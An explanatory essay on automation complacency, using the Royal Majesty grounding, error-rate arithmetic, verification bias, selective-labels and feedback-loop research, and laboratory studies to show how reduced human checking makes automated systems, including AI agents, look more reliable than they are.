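# How Trust in Automation Reduces Human Checking and Distorts the Record of Errors

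## What happens when people stop checking a system they trust?

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its risk warrants because it has usually worked. Researchers in human factors, who study how people and machines work together, have looked for it in control rooms, cockpits and ships. It is now also a concern for people who review the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. When people check less, they miss errors they should have caught. Those errors go unrecorded, so the system's log makes its performance look better than it is, which can seem to justify checking even less. Investigators reconstructed much of this process, almost hour by hour, after a cruise ship ran aground in 1995.

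### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston, normally a 41-hour trip. At 22:25 the next evening, in calm seas and with visibility of at least 10 miles, it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed it was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, but the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. These details come from *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

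The ship was steering itself. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a satellite positioning (GPS) receiver, corrected for wind and current, and held a programmed track. Fifty-two minutes after departure the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellites, the receiver fell back on dead reckoning: it estimated the ship's position from a known starting point, the heading and the speed, with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. From then on the autopilot followed the track only on its own display, while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at about half a mile an hour. Nobody noticed for some 33½ hours. (The NTSB puts it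 at more than 34, though its own times for the fault and the grounding give slightly less.)

The officers had several ways to find out that the ship was off its track. Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land, was working, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably a dozen miles or more off its track, and the NTSB concluded that no one had deliberately cross-checked the two systems. The second officer, who had the last watch, said that he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS. The depth alarm, normally set to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, was set to zero, the setting used in harbour. At 3 metres it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

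The chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place, but it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he later explained that the GPS and radar displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary. About half an hour into the second officer's watch, the lookouts reported a yellow light and, soon afterwards, several high red lights on Nantucket. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

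The crew did carry out other checks, but these were worthless. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but he copied the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart could not reveal a GPS error. The autopilot had an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and its own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. After the fault, both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. The master visited the bridge, looked at the plotted positions and the electronic map, and asked about the buoys. On one of those visits the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track. Everything he consulted, including his second officer's word about the buoy, depended on one receiver with no antenna.

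To explain why the crew worked this way, the NTSB wrote that the officers "may have believed" that 3½ years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. But the GPS had failed before, in episodes the crew called chopping, when something blocked or disturbed the satellite signal. The electronic map jumped about, the autopilot's alarm usually went off, and the trouble passed after a few minutes. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to reduce the chopping, and complaints dropped. From these episodes the officers had learned to expect that bad GPS data would be obvious, and on this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed quiet.

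A crew can pass on its trust in a machine to someone who has hardly used it. The second officer had joined the company on 1 May and had stood watches alone for less than three weeks, so he had not experienced the machine's years of good service himself. Presumably he picked up the habit from the colleagues who trained him, or brought it from another ship.

It is hard to say how much trust contributed to the accident. The NTSB listed overreliance on the automation first in its finding of probable cause, but it also cited poor training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. A wary crew might also have missed two small abbreviations in another room. The case shows how the process can work but not how often it does, because investigators write reports on ships that run aground, not on voyages when crews skipped the same checks and the cable held.

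### The loop

With that caution, the case gives a loop of four steps:

1. **Good results.** The GPS supplies correct positions on voyage after voyage.
2. **More trust.** The officers come to regard it as better than the other instruments on the bridge.
3. **Less checking.** Loran-C becomes the instrument to use if the GPS fails, and stops being the instrument that would show whether it has failed.
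4. **Fewer errors noticed.** A fault without a loud alarm passes unseen, and the hours it lasts count as more good results.

The ship's instruments recorded a small instance of the fourth step leading back to the first, which is easy to miss. A device at the back of the bridge automatically logged course and speed from the GPS. Its log shows that the cable failed at 12:52 and that good data returned at 13:09 for less than three minutes before the final loss. No officer noticed the first lapse. If the cable had held from 13:09 onwards, the ship would have strayed by a few hundred metres at most, and the passage would have been counted as another on which the GPS worked. Nobody knows how many earlier passages included a similar lapse.

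The loop on the Royal Majesty ended when the ship ran aground on a shoal. An error that grounds a ship is recorded even if nobody was checking, but many errors have no such obvious consequence and can go unrecorded.

### Terms

On the ship, automation complacency meant leaving the Loran-C unread because the GPS had been right for years. Automation bias, which is closely related, means accepting an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. The second officer showed this bias when he reported a buoy he had not seen, because the GPS showed the ship on track. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping and finds both in experts as well as novices. It links complacency to periods when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which doesn't closely match a quiet watch in good weather.

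A silent error produces no failed test, crash or complaint, so people find it only if they look for it. The loose cable was a silent error once its one-second chirp had ended, and the NTSB called it a "silent" failure.

The other terms mostly concern measurement and are easier to explain with an office example than with a ship. Suppose an AI agent enters 1,000 supplier invoices into a company's accounts and gets 50 wrong, and a clerk checks some of the entries.

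| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whoever checks the system's work: a person, unless the term is "automated checker" | The clerk |
| Record | The log of known successes and errors from which people judge a system's reliability | The company's list of entries made and mistakes found |
| True error rate | The share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices | 50 in 1,000, or 5% |
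| Checking rate | The share of outputs that a reviewer examines | The clerk opens 200 entries in 1,000, or 20% |
| Detection probability | The chance that a reviewer who examines a wrong output sees that it is wrong | Of 10 wrong entries she opens, the clerk spots 8, or 80% |
| Recorded error rate | Errors noticed and logged, divided by all outputs | 8 in 1,000, or 0.8% |
| Random audit | Close examination of outputs chosen by chance, with known probabilities of selection | An accountant draws 50 of the 1,000 entries by lot and traces each to its invoice |
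| Planted error | A known error inserted into the reviewer's work to measure the detection probability | A manager slips in 20 altered entries and counts how many the clerk reports |
| Approval prompt | A request by an AI agent for permission to take one action | A message asks the clerk to allow a payment before the agent makes it |

The agent is wrong 5% of the time and its record shows 0.8%, and the whole difference lies in how the clerk works.

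### Two separate harms

The obvious harm of complacency is the damage done by errors that nobody stopped. In the office, 42 wrong entries go through and the company pays the wrong sums.

The other harm is to whoever has to judge the system. A manager who sees 0.8% cannot tell a good agent with a thorough clerk from a bad agent with a hurried clerk. The paper chart on the Royal Majesty had the same defect, since the hourly positions would have been on the track whether the ship was on course or 17 miles away. The master looked at this evidence repeatedly, but it could not have shown that the ship was off course.

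Damage from uncaught errors and ignorance of the error rate can each occur without the other. If nobody checks a system for a year and it happens to make no mistakes, it has done no damage, but its owners still do not know how reliable it is. The two problems also need different remedies. A manager can learn how often an agent is wrong by randomly auditing last month's invoices, but this does not recover the money. A fixed cap on payments limits the damage but reveals almost nothing about the error rate.

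### Where the idea comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published twelve years before the grounding and concerned mainly with industrial control rooms, argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation. Citing experiments on vigilance, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect faults, but someone must notice when the alarms fail, and operators will not do this well if the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Managers may require a written log to hold the operator's attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".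 (The Royal Majesty's officers copied positions every hour from a screen that also displayed SOL and DR.) Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they seldom need human intervention. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, but it cites none for the claim most relevant here, that operators monitor poorly after a long period of acceptable service. It also does not discuss how an inattentive operator affects the record by which others judge the machine.

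### Which links need evidence

Good results plausibly lead people to trust a system, but studies need to measure how quickly that trust grows and how far it drops after a failure they notice.

It is harder to show that trust leads people to check less. Checking takes time, and a person who checks a reliable system less often may be using that time sensibly. To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to show that people check less than the risk warrants and that trust is the cause, since workload, boredom or a badly placed screen could produce the same behaviour.

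When errors are silent, less checking almost by definition means fewer errors noticed. The share of errors that are silent is unknown, as is the share that a reviewer would have caught by looking.

A record that makes a system look more reliable than it is can lead to even less checking only if people use that record when they decide how much to check. The Royal Majesty case supports this step least. The NTSB describes no occasion on which the master or the company reviewed the GPS's history and dropped a check because of it. Under the company's standing instruction of July 1992, officers had to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not have to compare the GPS with Loran-C. The ship had entered service only a month earlier, so the GPS aboard had hardly any record to go by.

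## How can an unchanged system appear to improve?

One line of arithmetic separates a system's own errors from the habits of the people who look for them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system produces N outputs in a month and a share *e* of them are wrong. A reviewer examines a share *c* of the outputs. If she picks them without regard to whether they are likely to be wrong, about *c* × *e* × N errors pass in front of her, and she notices a share *d* of those. Dividing by N gives

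recorded error rate = true error rate × checking rate × detection probability, or *r* = *e* × *c* × *d*.

For the supplier invoices, that is 5% × 20% × 80% = 0.8%. The formula assumes that the reviewer never logs a correct output as an error and that only she logs errors.

Only *e* describes the system, but a fall in either of the other factors lowers the recorded rate exactly as a real improvement would.

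A hypothetical system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and 2% of them are wrong. In January, the reviewer checks every output and notices 80% of the errors. By June, she checks only a tenth of the outputs and, because she is hurried, notices only 40% of the errors in them. In July, the work changes and the true error rate triples.

| | January | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2% | 2% | 6% |
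| Checking rate | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection probability | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors made | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Errors noticed | 160 | 8 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 192 | 576 |
| Recorded error rate | 1.6% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Errors noticed, as a share of outputs checked | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The recorded error rate falls by a factor of 20 between January and June, although the system has not changed. In July the system makes three times as many errors, but the recorded rate is still 85% lower than in January. The number of errors that get through each month has risen from 40 in January to 576 in July.

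A manager who compares July with June, on the other hand, correctly sees that the error rate has tripled. As long as *c* and *d* stay constant, the recorded rate is proportional to the true one. Comparisons over long periods are risky because people's habits have had time to change.

Medical records show the same effect. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a meta-analysis, compared how often different studies recorded blood clots. The pooled rate was 5.5% in four groups of patients whose doctors looked for clots only when they had a clinical reason. The rate was 15.1% in one group that had a routine ultrasound scan on the seventh day, and 20.7% in another that was scanned twice a week. Scanning probably explains much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because each of the higher figures comes from a single group and the patients may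 have differed in other ways.

### Dividing by the outputs checked

One fix is to divide the errors noticed by the number of outputs examined, instead of by all outputs. The result is *e* × *d*, shown in the bottom row of the table. It doesn't depend on the checking rate, and July now looks worse than January, as it should.

Weaker detection still distorts the figure. The system appears to have halved its errors between January and June, and July's error rate appears to be one and a half times January's when it is actually three times as high. Dividing by *d* as well would fix this, but *d* can't be calculated from an ordinary log, which records the errors a reviewer looked at and missed as correct outputs. Measuring *d* requires a separate test, such as planting errors for the reviewer to find.

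The repair also assumes that the reviewer picks outputs without regard to their risk, but a good reviewer has good reason to pick the riskiest. Suppose that in June she checks the 1,000 outputs that look most doubtful, and these contain 100 of the 200 errors. At 40% detection she notices 40, five times as many as before. This is a better use of her time, but the error rate she records among checked outputs is now 4%, twice the true rate.

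Medical statisticians call a distortion of this kind verification bias. To find out how good a screening test is, researchers compare its results with a definitive examination such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening result was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical case in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

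- 100 people have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50.
- 400 people have normal scans. Doctors biopsy 40 of them and find cancer in 5.

Among people who had biopsies, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, applies the proportions found among the biopsied to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (an eighth). The scan therefore picked up 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%. Most of the cancers it missed were in people who had no biopsy.

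The correction works only under two conditions. First, the test result alone must decide who gets the definitive examination. If doctors also act on other information about the patient, the proportions will be biased, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption where people make the decisions, because cases that look obvious to every expert are never checked. If the accounts clerk never opens invoices from one familiar supplier, reweighting the other invoices cannot show how many of that supplier's are wrong.

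### Biased records and thin records

If the reviewer had chosen her 1,000 June outputs at random, and the manager knew both the checking rate and the detection probability, he could correctly work back from 0.08% to 2%. But his estimate would still rest on only 8 noticed errors. By chance alone, a count of 8 typically varies by about 3 in either direction, or more than a third, whereas a count of 160 varies by about 13, or 8%. If the checking rate fell to 1%, the reviewer would notice fewer than one error a month on average, and almost half of all months would pass with none.

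That record is small, so it takes a long time to become informative, but it is right on average, whereas a biased record stays wrong however long it gets. If June's habits lasted a year, the log would hold 96 errors in 120,000 outputs. That would look like solid evidence of a 0.08% error rate, which is one twenty-fifth of the real one.

Correcting for the bias does not make up for having few checked cases, as Cronin and Vickers demonstrate. In their example, 5 of the 40 people biopsied after a normal scan had cancer. If 2 had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if only 1 had, 87%. One patient's diagnosis in a study of 500 can therefore change the corrected sensitivity by ten percentage points.

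Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive examination, and repeated it 2,000 times. They measured the test's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The true value was 0.750. The corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so they had very little bias, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. Cronin and Vickers judged such a study to be about as precise as one 98% smaller. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. That study had recorded no missed cases, and a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

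Both problems get worse as checking falls, and they are easy to confuse because each can produce a log with hardly any errors.

### Closing the loop

In the January-to-July example, the reviewer's habits changed for reasons the arithmetic didn't include, whereas in the loop the reviewer checks less because of the record itself. An invented rule illustrates how this could happen.

A manager decides to have every output checked when the recorded error rate is 2%, and proportionately fewer when it is lower. Each month he divides last month's recorded rate by 2% to set the share of outputs to be checked. The true error rate stays at 2%, and the reviewer always notices 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks.

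| Month | Checking rate | Recorded error rate | Errors missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.60% | 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.28% | 72 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.02% | 98 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.52% | 148 |
| 12 | 9% | 0.14% | 186 |

Checking falls by a fifth every month, towards zero. The reviewer is as good at spotting errors in month 12 as in month 1, and the manager has followed his policy exactly. His mistake is to use a rate that falls whenever he cuts the checks, so each cut makes the system seem to have improved when he next calculates the rate.

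The rule can still increase checking when the system really deteriorates. Each month it multiplies the checking rate by *e* × *d* divided by 2%, so checking shrinks when *e* × *d* is below 2% and grows when it is above. At 80% detection, checking grows if the true error rate exceeds 2.5%. If the true rate tripled to 6% when checking had fallen to 1%, checking would grow 2.4-fold each month and be complete again after six months. At 40% detection, the same recovery would take more than two years.

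Checking can also stop entirely. If the reviewer checks 1% of outputs and the true error rate is still 2%, she examines 100 outputs and has about a one in five chance of noticing no errors. The recorded error rate is then zero, so the next month's checking rate is also zero. After that, the log would show no new errors even if every output were wrong.

If the manager instead applies the same rule to errors found as a share of outputs checked, the first month's share is 1.6%, so he sets checking to 80%. It stays there, apart from small variations in real counts, because the share no longer depends on how much the reviewer checks. If the true error rate tripled, the rule would raise checking to 100% the next month. Weaker detection would still lower the level, to 40% if the reviewer noticed only 40% of errors, but checking would then hold steady instead of continuing to fall.

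The rule is an illustration, not a description of any organisation. People mostly relax their checks by feel, and they respond to more than one number. Police patrols are a more realistic example. Some cities use software to decide where to send officers, then feed what the officers find back into the software.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, red and black. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

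When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the model never learns this. The share of red balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer will, with probability 1, end up going only to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate. In a simulation based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, the model sent every patrol to the one of two neighbourhoods with more crime, although patrols in proportion to crime would have gone there 56.7% of the time.

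The fault resembles the manager's, since the urn adds up discoveries without dividing by visits. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding finds in proportion to how often police visit. If patrols go to one neighbourhood on 90% of days and the other on 10%, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. With that change, the urn converges on the true ratio of crime rates. The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol, which amounts to assuming that the detection probability is the same everywhere. In the checking loop, a trusted system is like the neighbourhood that patrols have stopped visiting.

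### When the loop does not start

Some errors announce themselves, as the one on the Royal Majesty finally did. If a share *a* of all errors reach the log this way, whether or not anyone was checking, the identity becomes

*r* = *e* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *d*].

The recorded rate can then never fall below *e* × *a*, which is enough to keep checking from collapsing under the manager's rule. Checking levels off at 83% if half of all errors come to light without a check, and at 36% if a tenth do. The loop in its pure form therefore requires that almost all errors stay hidden unless someone checks. But the errors that come to light on their own may differ in kind from the hidden ones. Complaints about late payments, for example, don't show how many payments went to the wrong account.

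Doctors' records from the pandemic suggest this difference between loud and silent errors. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, another meta-analysis, found 16 studies that reported how many patients had a CT scan for clots in the lungs. Studies that scanned a larger share of their patients reported more clots overall, and the share scanned accounted for 69% of the variation between studies. When the analysis left out clots confined to the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, it found no such correlation, though 16 studies are too few to rule out a weaker one. Larger clots presumably make patients ill enough that doctors find them anyway.

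In the policing model, calls from residents correspond to errors that come to light without anyone checking. Ensign and colleagues found that these calls reduce the runaway feedback but do not eliminate it. When the simulation gave residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, the division of patrols still converged to the wrong proportions.

The loop also cannot start if the recorded rate does not affect checking, for instance because a contract or regulator fixes the share of outputs that someone must examine. The log can still mislead readers if detection weakens, but it cannot reduce checking.

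### Feedback from only one choice

In lending, bail and hiring, only one of the two possible decisions produces evidence about whether it was right. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as the main example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The judge may also have noticed things in the courtroom that are not in the case file, so released defendants may differ from jailed ones in ways that statistics cannot adjust for.

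Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and removes those an algorithm ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often the stricter judge's released defendants did. Everyone in the comparison was released, so the outcomes are known. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants, and it provides no information about people whom even the lenient judge would have jailed.

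D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the example of small loans to explain recent results by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A bank has repayment data for the applicants its loan officers approved, including any the algorithm would have refused. It has none for applicants the officers refused but the algorithm would have approved, who might all have repaid or all have defaulted. The uncertainty about the algorithm's performance is proportional to the number of these applicants. A randomised trial can measure exactly whether officers who use the algorithm decide better than officers who don't, but it gives only upper and lower limits on how well the algorithm would perform alone.

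Unchecked work is a milder case because the missing evidence can usually be recovered by paying someone to check the work later. An invoice that nobody checked is still in the files, and an accountant can review it next month, whereas a loan that was never made has no outcome to discover.

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) analyzes the mistakes of a learner who must accept or reject each item in a series and is told the right answer only after accepting. If the items are apples, the learner tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. A reviewer is in a similar position. Opening a correct output wastes her effort, like tasting a rotten apple, and letting a wrong output through unopened is a mistake she never sees, like discarding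 a good one.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates the main result from this early work. Suppose a learner who always hears the right answer would wrongly accept at most *A* items and wrongly reject at most *B*. A learner with apple-tasting feedback can then keep its expected mistakes over *T* items to at most *A* + 2√(*T* × *B*). If *A* and *B* are both 4 and *T* is 10,000, the limit is 8 mistakes with full feedback and 404 expected mistakes with apple-tasting feedback.

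A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. The learner has a small probability *p* of tasting each apple it would otherwise discard, which wastes up to *p* × T bites. For each of its *B* wrong beliefs, it throws away about 1/*p* good apples before a taste exposes the mistake. The sum of these two losses is smallest, at 2√(T × *B*), when *p* = √(*B*/T). In the example, *p* is 2%, and the learner wastes about 200 bites and throws away about 200 good apples. If it tasted less often, it would waste fewer bites but throw away more good apples.

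Learners of this kind depend on chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* reports that every earlier method did too, except on trivial tasks, and that its own method works without chance on a wide range of problems.

How many extra mistakes missing feedback causes depends on what the learner does by default. Raman and colleagues compare two orchards, each with endlessly many kinds of apple. In the first, only one kind is rotten, and a learner who tastes everything makes a single mistake, on first biting into that kind. In the second, only one kind is good. With full feedback the learner would again make only one mistake, but a learner who has to taste an apple to find out whether it is good makes more and more mistakes as the number of apples grows. The reviewer of a reliable system is much like the learner in the second orchard, because few outputs are worth opening and she learns nothing from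 those she leaves closed.

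## Why do people check reliable automation less?

Bainbridge had no experiment to support her claim about inattentive operators. Ten years after her paper, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and his colleagues ran one. Most laboratory studies of complacency since then have used the same design or challenged it.

### A simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in total. In the main experiment, which an earlier report describes in detail (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*), 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level,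 and monitored four gauges.

Software monitored the gauges. A pointer shifted away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the software caught the fault, lit a red lamp and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press a key. The simulation reset the fault after ten seconds, whether or not anyone had noticed.

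For half the people, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked through four half-hour sessions, and for the last 20 minutes the software caught no faults.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten-minute block. In every later block, the people with changeable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate was above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. The average rates in the 1993 paper are 82% for the changeable group and 33% for the steady group. When the software stopped working altogether, the steady group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

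Several simple explanations don't fit the results. Both groups had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand, they reacted equally fast, and their scores on the joystick and fuel tasks did not differ significantly. In the other experiment, where people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly everything regardless of how reliable the software was.

The set-up also contained a small version of the loop, though the researchers did not present it that way. A red lamp lit each time the software succeeded. When the person missed a failure, the pointer went back to normal under a green light, so nothing showed them that the software had failed. Someone on the 87.5% schedule who missed both failures in a block would have seen only the 14 successes, and might reasonably have concluded that the software was perfect.

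### Steady or reliable?

When the software's reliability stayed constant, people whose software missed 7 of 16 faults monitored no better than those whose software missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues found this "somewhat surprising". It fits poorly with the usual explanation that people relax because a system is good, since the group with the worse software should then have stayed alert.

The researchers had predicted that consistent reliability would matter. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and that the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, software whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps the view from hardening. But the experiment is weak evidence that the level of reliability is irrelevant. Its 24 participants were split over four schedules,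 and with only about six people on each, only a large difference would have shown up. Also, nobody in ordinary life relies on a monitor that misses one fault in eight. The researchers themselves pointed to systems that are between 99% and 100% reliable, where they thought complacency could still do harm after a total failure.

In a recent experiment, an automated aid's accuracy had to fall further before people reported a decline if the aid had started out more accurate. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed data from 60 people who used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its accuracy then stayed the same or silently fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and people pressed a button as soon as they believed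 it had got worse. After 100 screens, people had an even chance of reporting a drop of 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75%, and a drop of 4.6 points if it had started at 90%.

Based on the statistics alone, we would expect the opposite result, because the same five-point drop in reliability is easier to detect in the more reliable aid. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 screens from 10 to 15, while chance typically moves the count by about 3. A fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, but chance typically moves that count by more than 4.

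The fitted curves suggest that people with the more reliable aid wanted more evidence before reporting a decline. When the aid had not declined, a typical person with the 75% aid had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. When the aid had lost 10 points, the chances were 91% and 94%. So people with the 90% aid could tell a large decline from none at least as well as the others, but with small declines they often never saw enough evidence to report one. They were checking every screen, so the delay came from how they judged the errors they saw. A reviewer who opens every output of a trusted system could be just as slow to conclude that it has deteriorated.

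People can check automation less without feeling more trust in it. Trust is an attitude and dependence is a behaviour, and the correlation between them is often positive but low, according to slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies. A questionnaire showing that reviewers distrust a system is therefore poor evidence that they are checking it. The "more trust" step in the loop may be a loose description of a change mostly in habits and expectations.

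### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey explain complacency as mostly a matter of where attention goes. A person with three tasks can't watch everything at once. If she neglects the joystick, it drifts within seconds and she sees it drift. The gauges usually need no action from her, so each glance at them takes attention from the joystick and almost always shows that nothing is wrong. Over time she glances at them less. When people had only the gauges to watch, a glance took no attention from other tasks, so the software's reliability no longer mattered.

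*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used a test closer to real work than experiments with several failures in every block. People doing several tasks had to catch one failure in a half-hour session. Fewer caught it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Each person had only one failure to catch, so the detection rates are coarse. The experiment also can't separate two possible causes of the decline, because by the last ten minutes people had seen the automation work correctly for longer and were also more tired.

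The attentional account makes it less surprising that experts are affected. An expert reads a gauge faster and understands it better than a novice, but she still has to look at it, and she has probably seen the system work properly for far more hours. Practice on a system that works properly has a similar effect, because people learn again with each extra hour that looking is not worth it. The review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The conclusion about training is too strong if training includes letting people see the system fail, as it did in some later experiments.

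Bainbridge's point about uneventful displays better explains why people check less on a quiet watch, like the Royal Majesty's last before it ran aground. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since a reviewer with too many tasks needs fewer, while a bored one may need more.

### The first wrong answer

In the gauge experiments, the software failed by staying silent. Many systems now fail by giving a wrong answer, which seems to be worse. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people run a simulated environmental process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was perfect for several trials, then failed by giving one group no advice and the other group wrong advice.

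The working aid had made people faster and more accurate and had lightened their workload. Both kinds of failure undid some of these gains. People who lost the aid were slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The likely reason is that people know they have to work out the diagnosis themselves when the advice disappears, while wrong advice looks exactly like the right advice they have been getting.

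Automation helps while it works, but its failures may also do more damage when it had taken over more of the job, as Wickens (2021) suggests in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with three aids that did different amounts of the work. People had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most highly automated aid, but complacency and bias appeared with all three. Giving the machine less to do may therefore preserve people's ability to take over without making them check any better.

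Manzey and colleagues also separated three ways in which people end up following wrong advice. Some do not open all the readings that would expose it. Others open them, see the contradiction and explain it away. Others look at the contradicting reading but do not take it in. A log of opened screens would reveal the first group's low checking rate. In the other two groups, the checking rate appears normal but the detection probability has fallen, so a manager who counts only what people opened would miss the problem.

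### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also detect less when the thing they are looking for is rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, showed people cluttered pictures of everyday objects, similar to X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but people had learned that the answer was nearly always no, so they stopped searching sooner and needed more convincing before saying yes.

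A system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch by making fewer of them. This effect is too small to cancel the benefit of fewer errors. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 tools at the highest rate, 16 at the middle one and 3 at the lowest. The effect alone also distorts the record only slightly, far less than cuts in the checking rate can. If a system's true error rate fell from 10% to 1%, and reviewers who check everything behaved like these searchers, the recorded rate would fall from 8.4% to 0.7%. The record would show a twelvefold improvement when the real one was tenfold.

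Researchers have disagreed about what the effect is. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the effect almost vanished. Apparently many of the misses came from people who had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder pictures people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so mistaken key presses explain only part of the effect.

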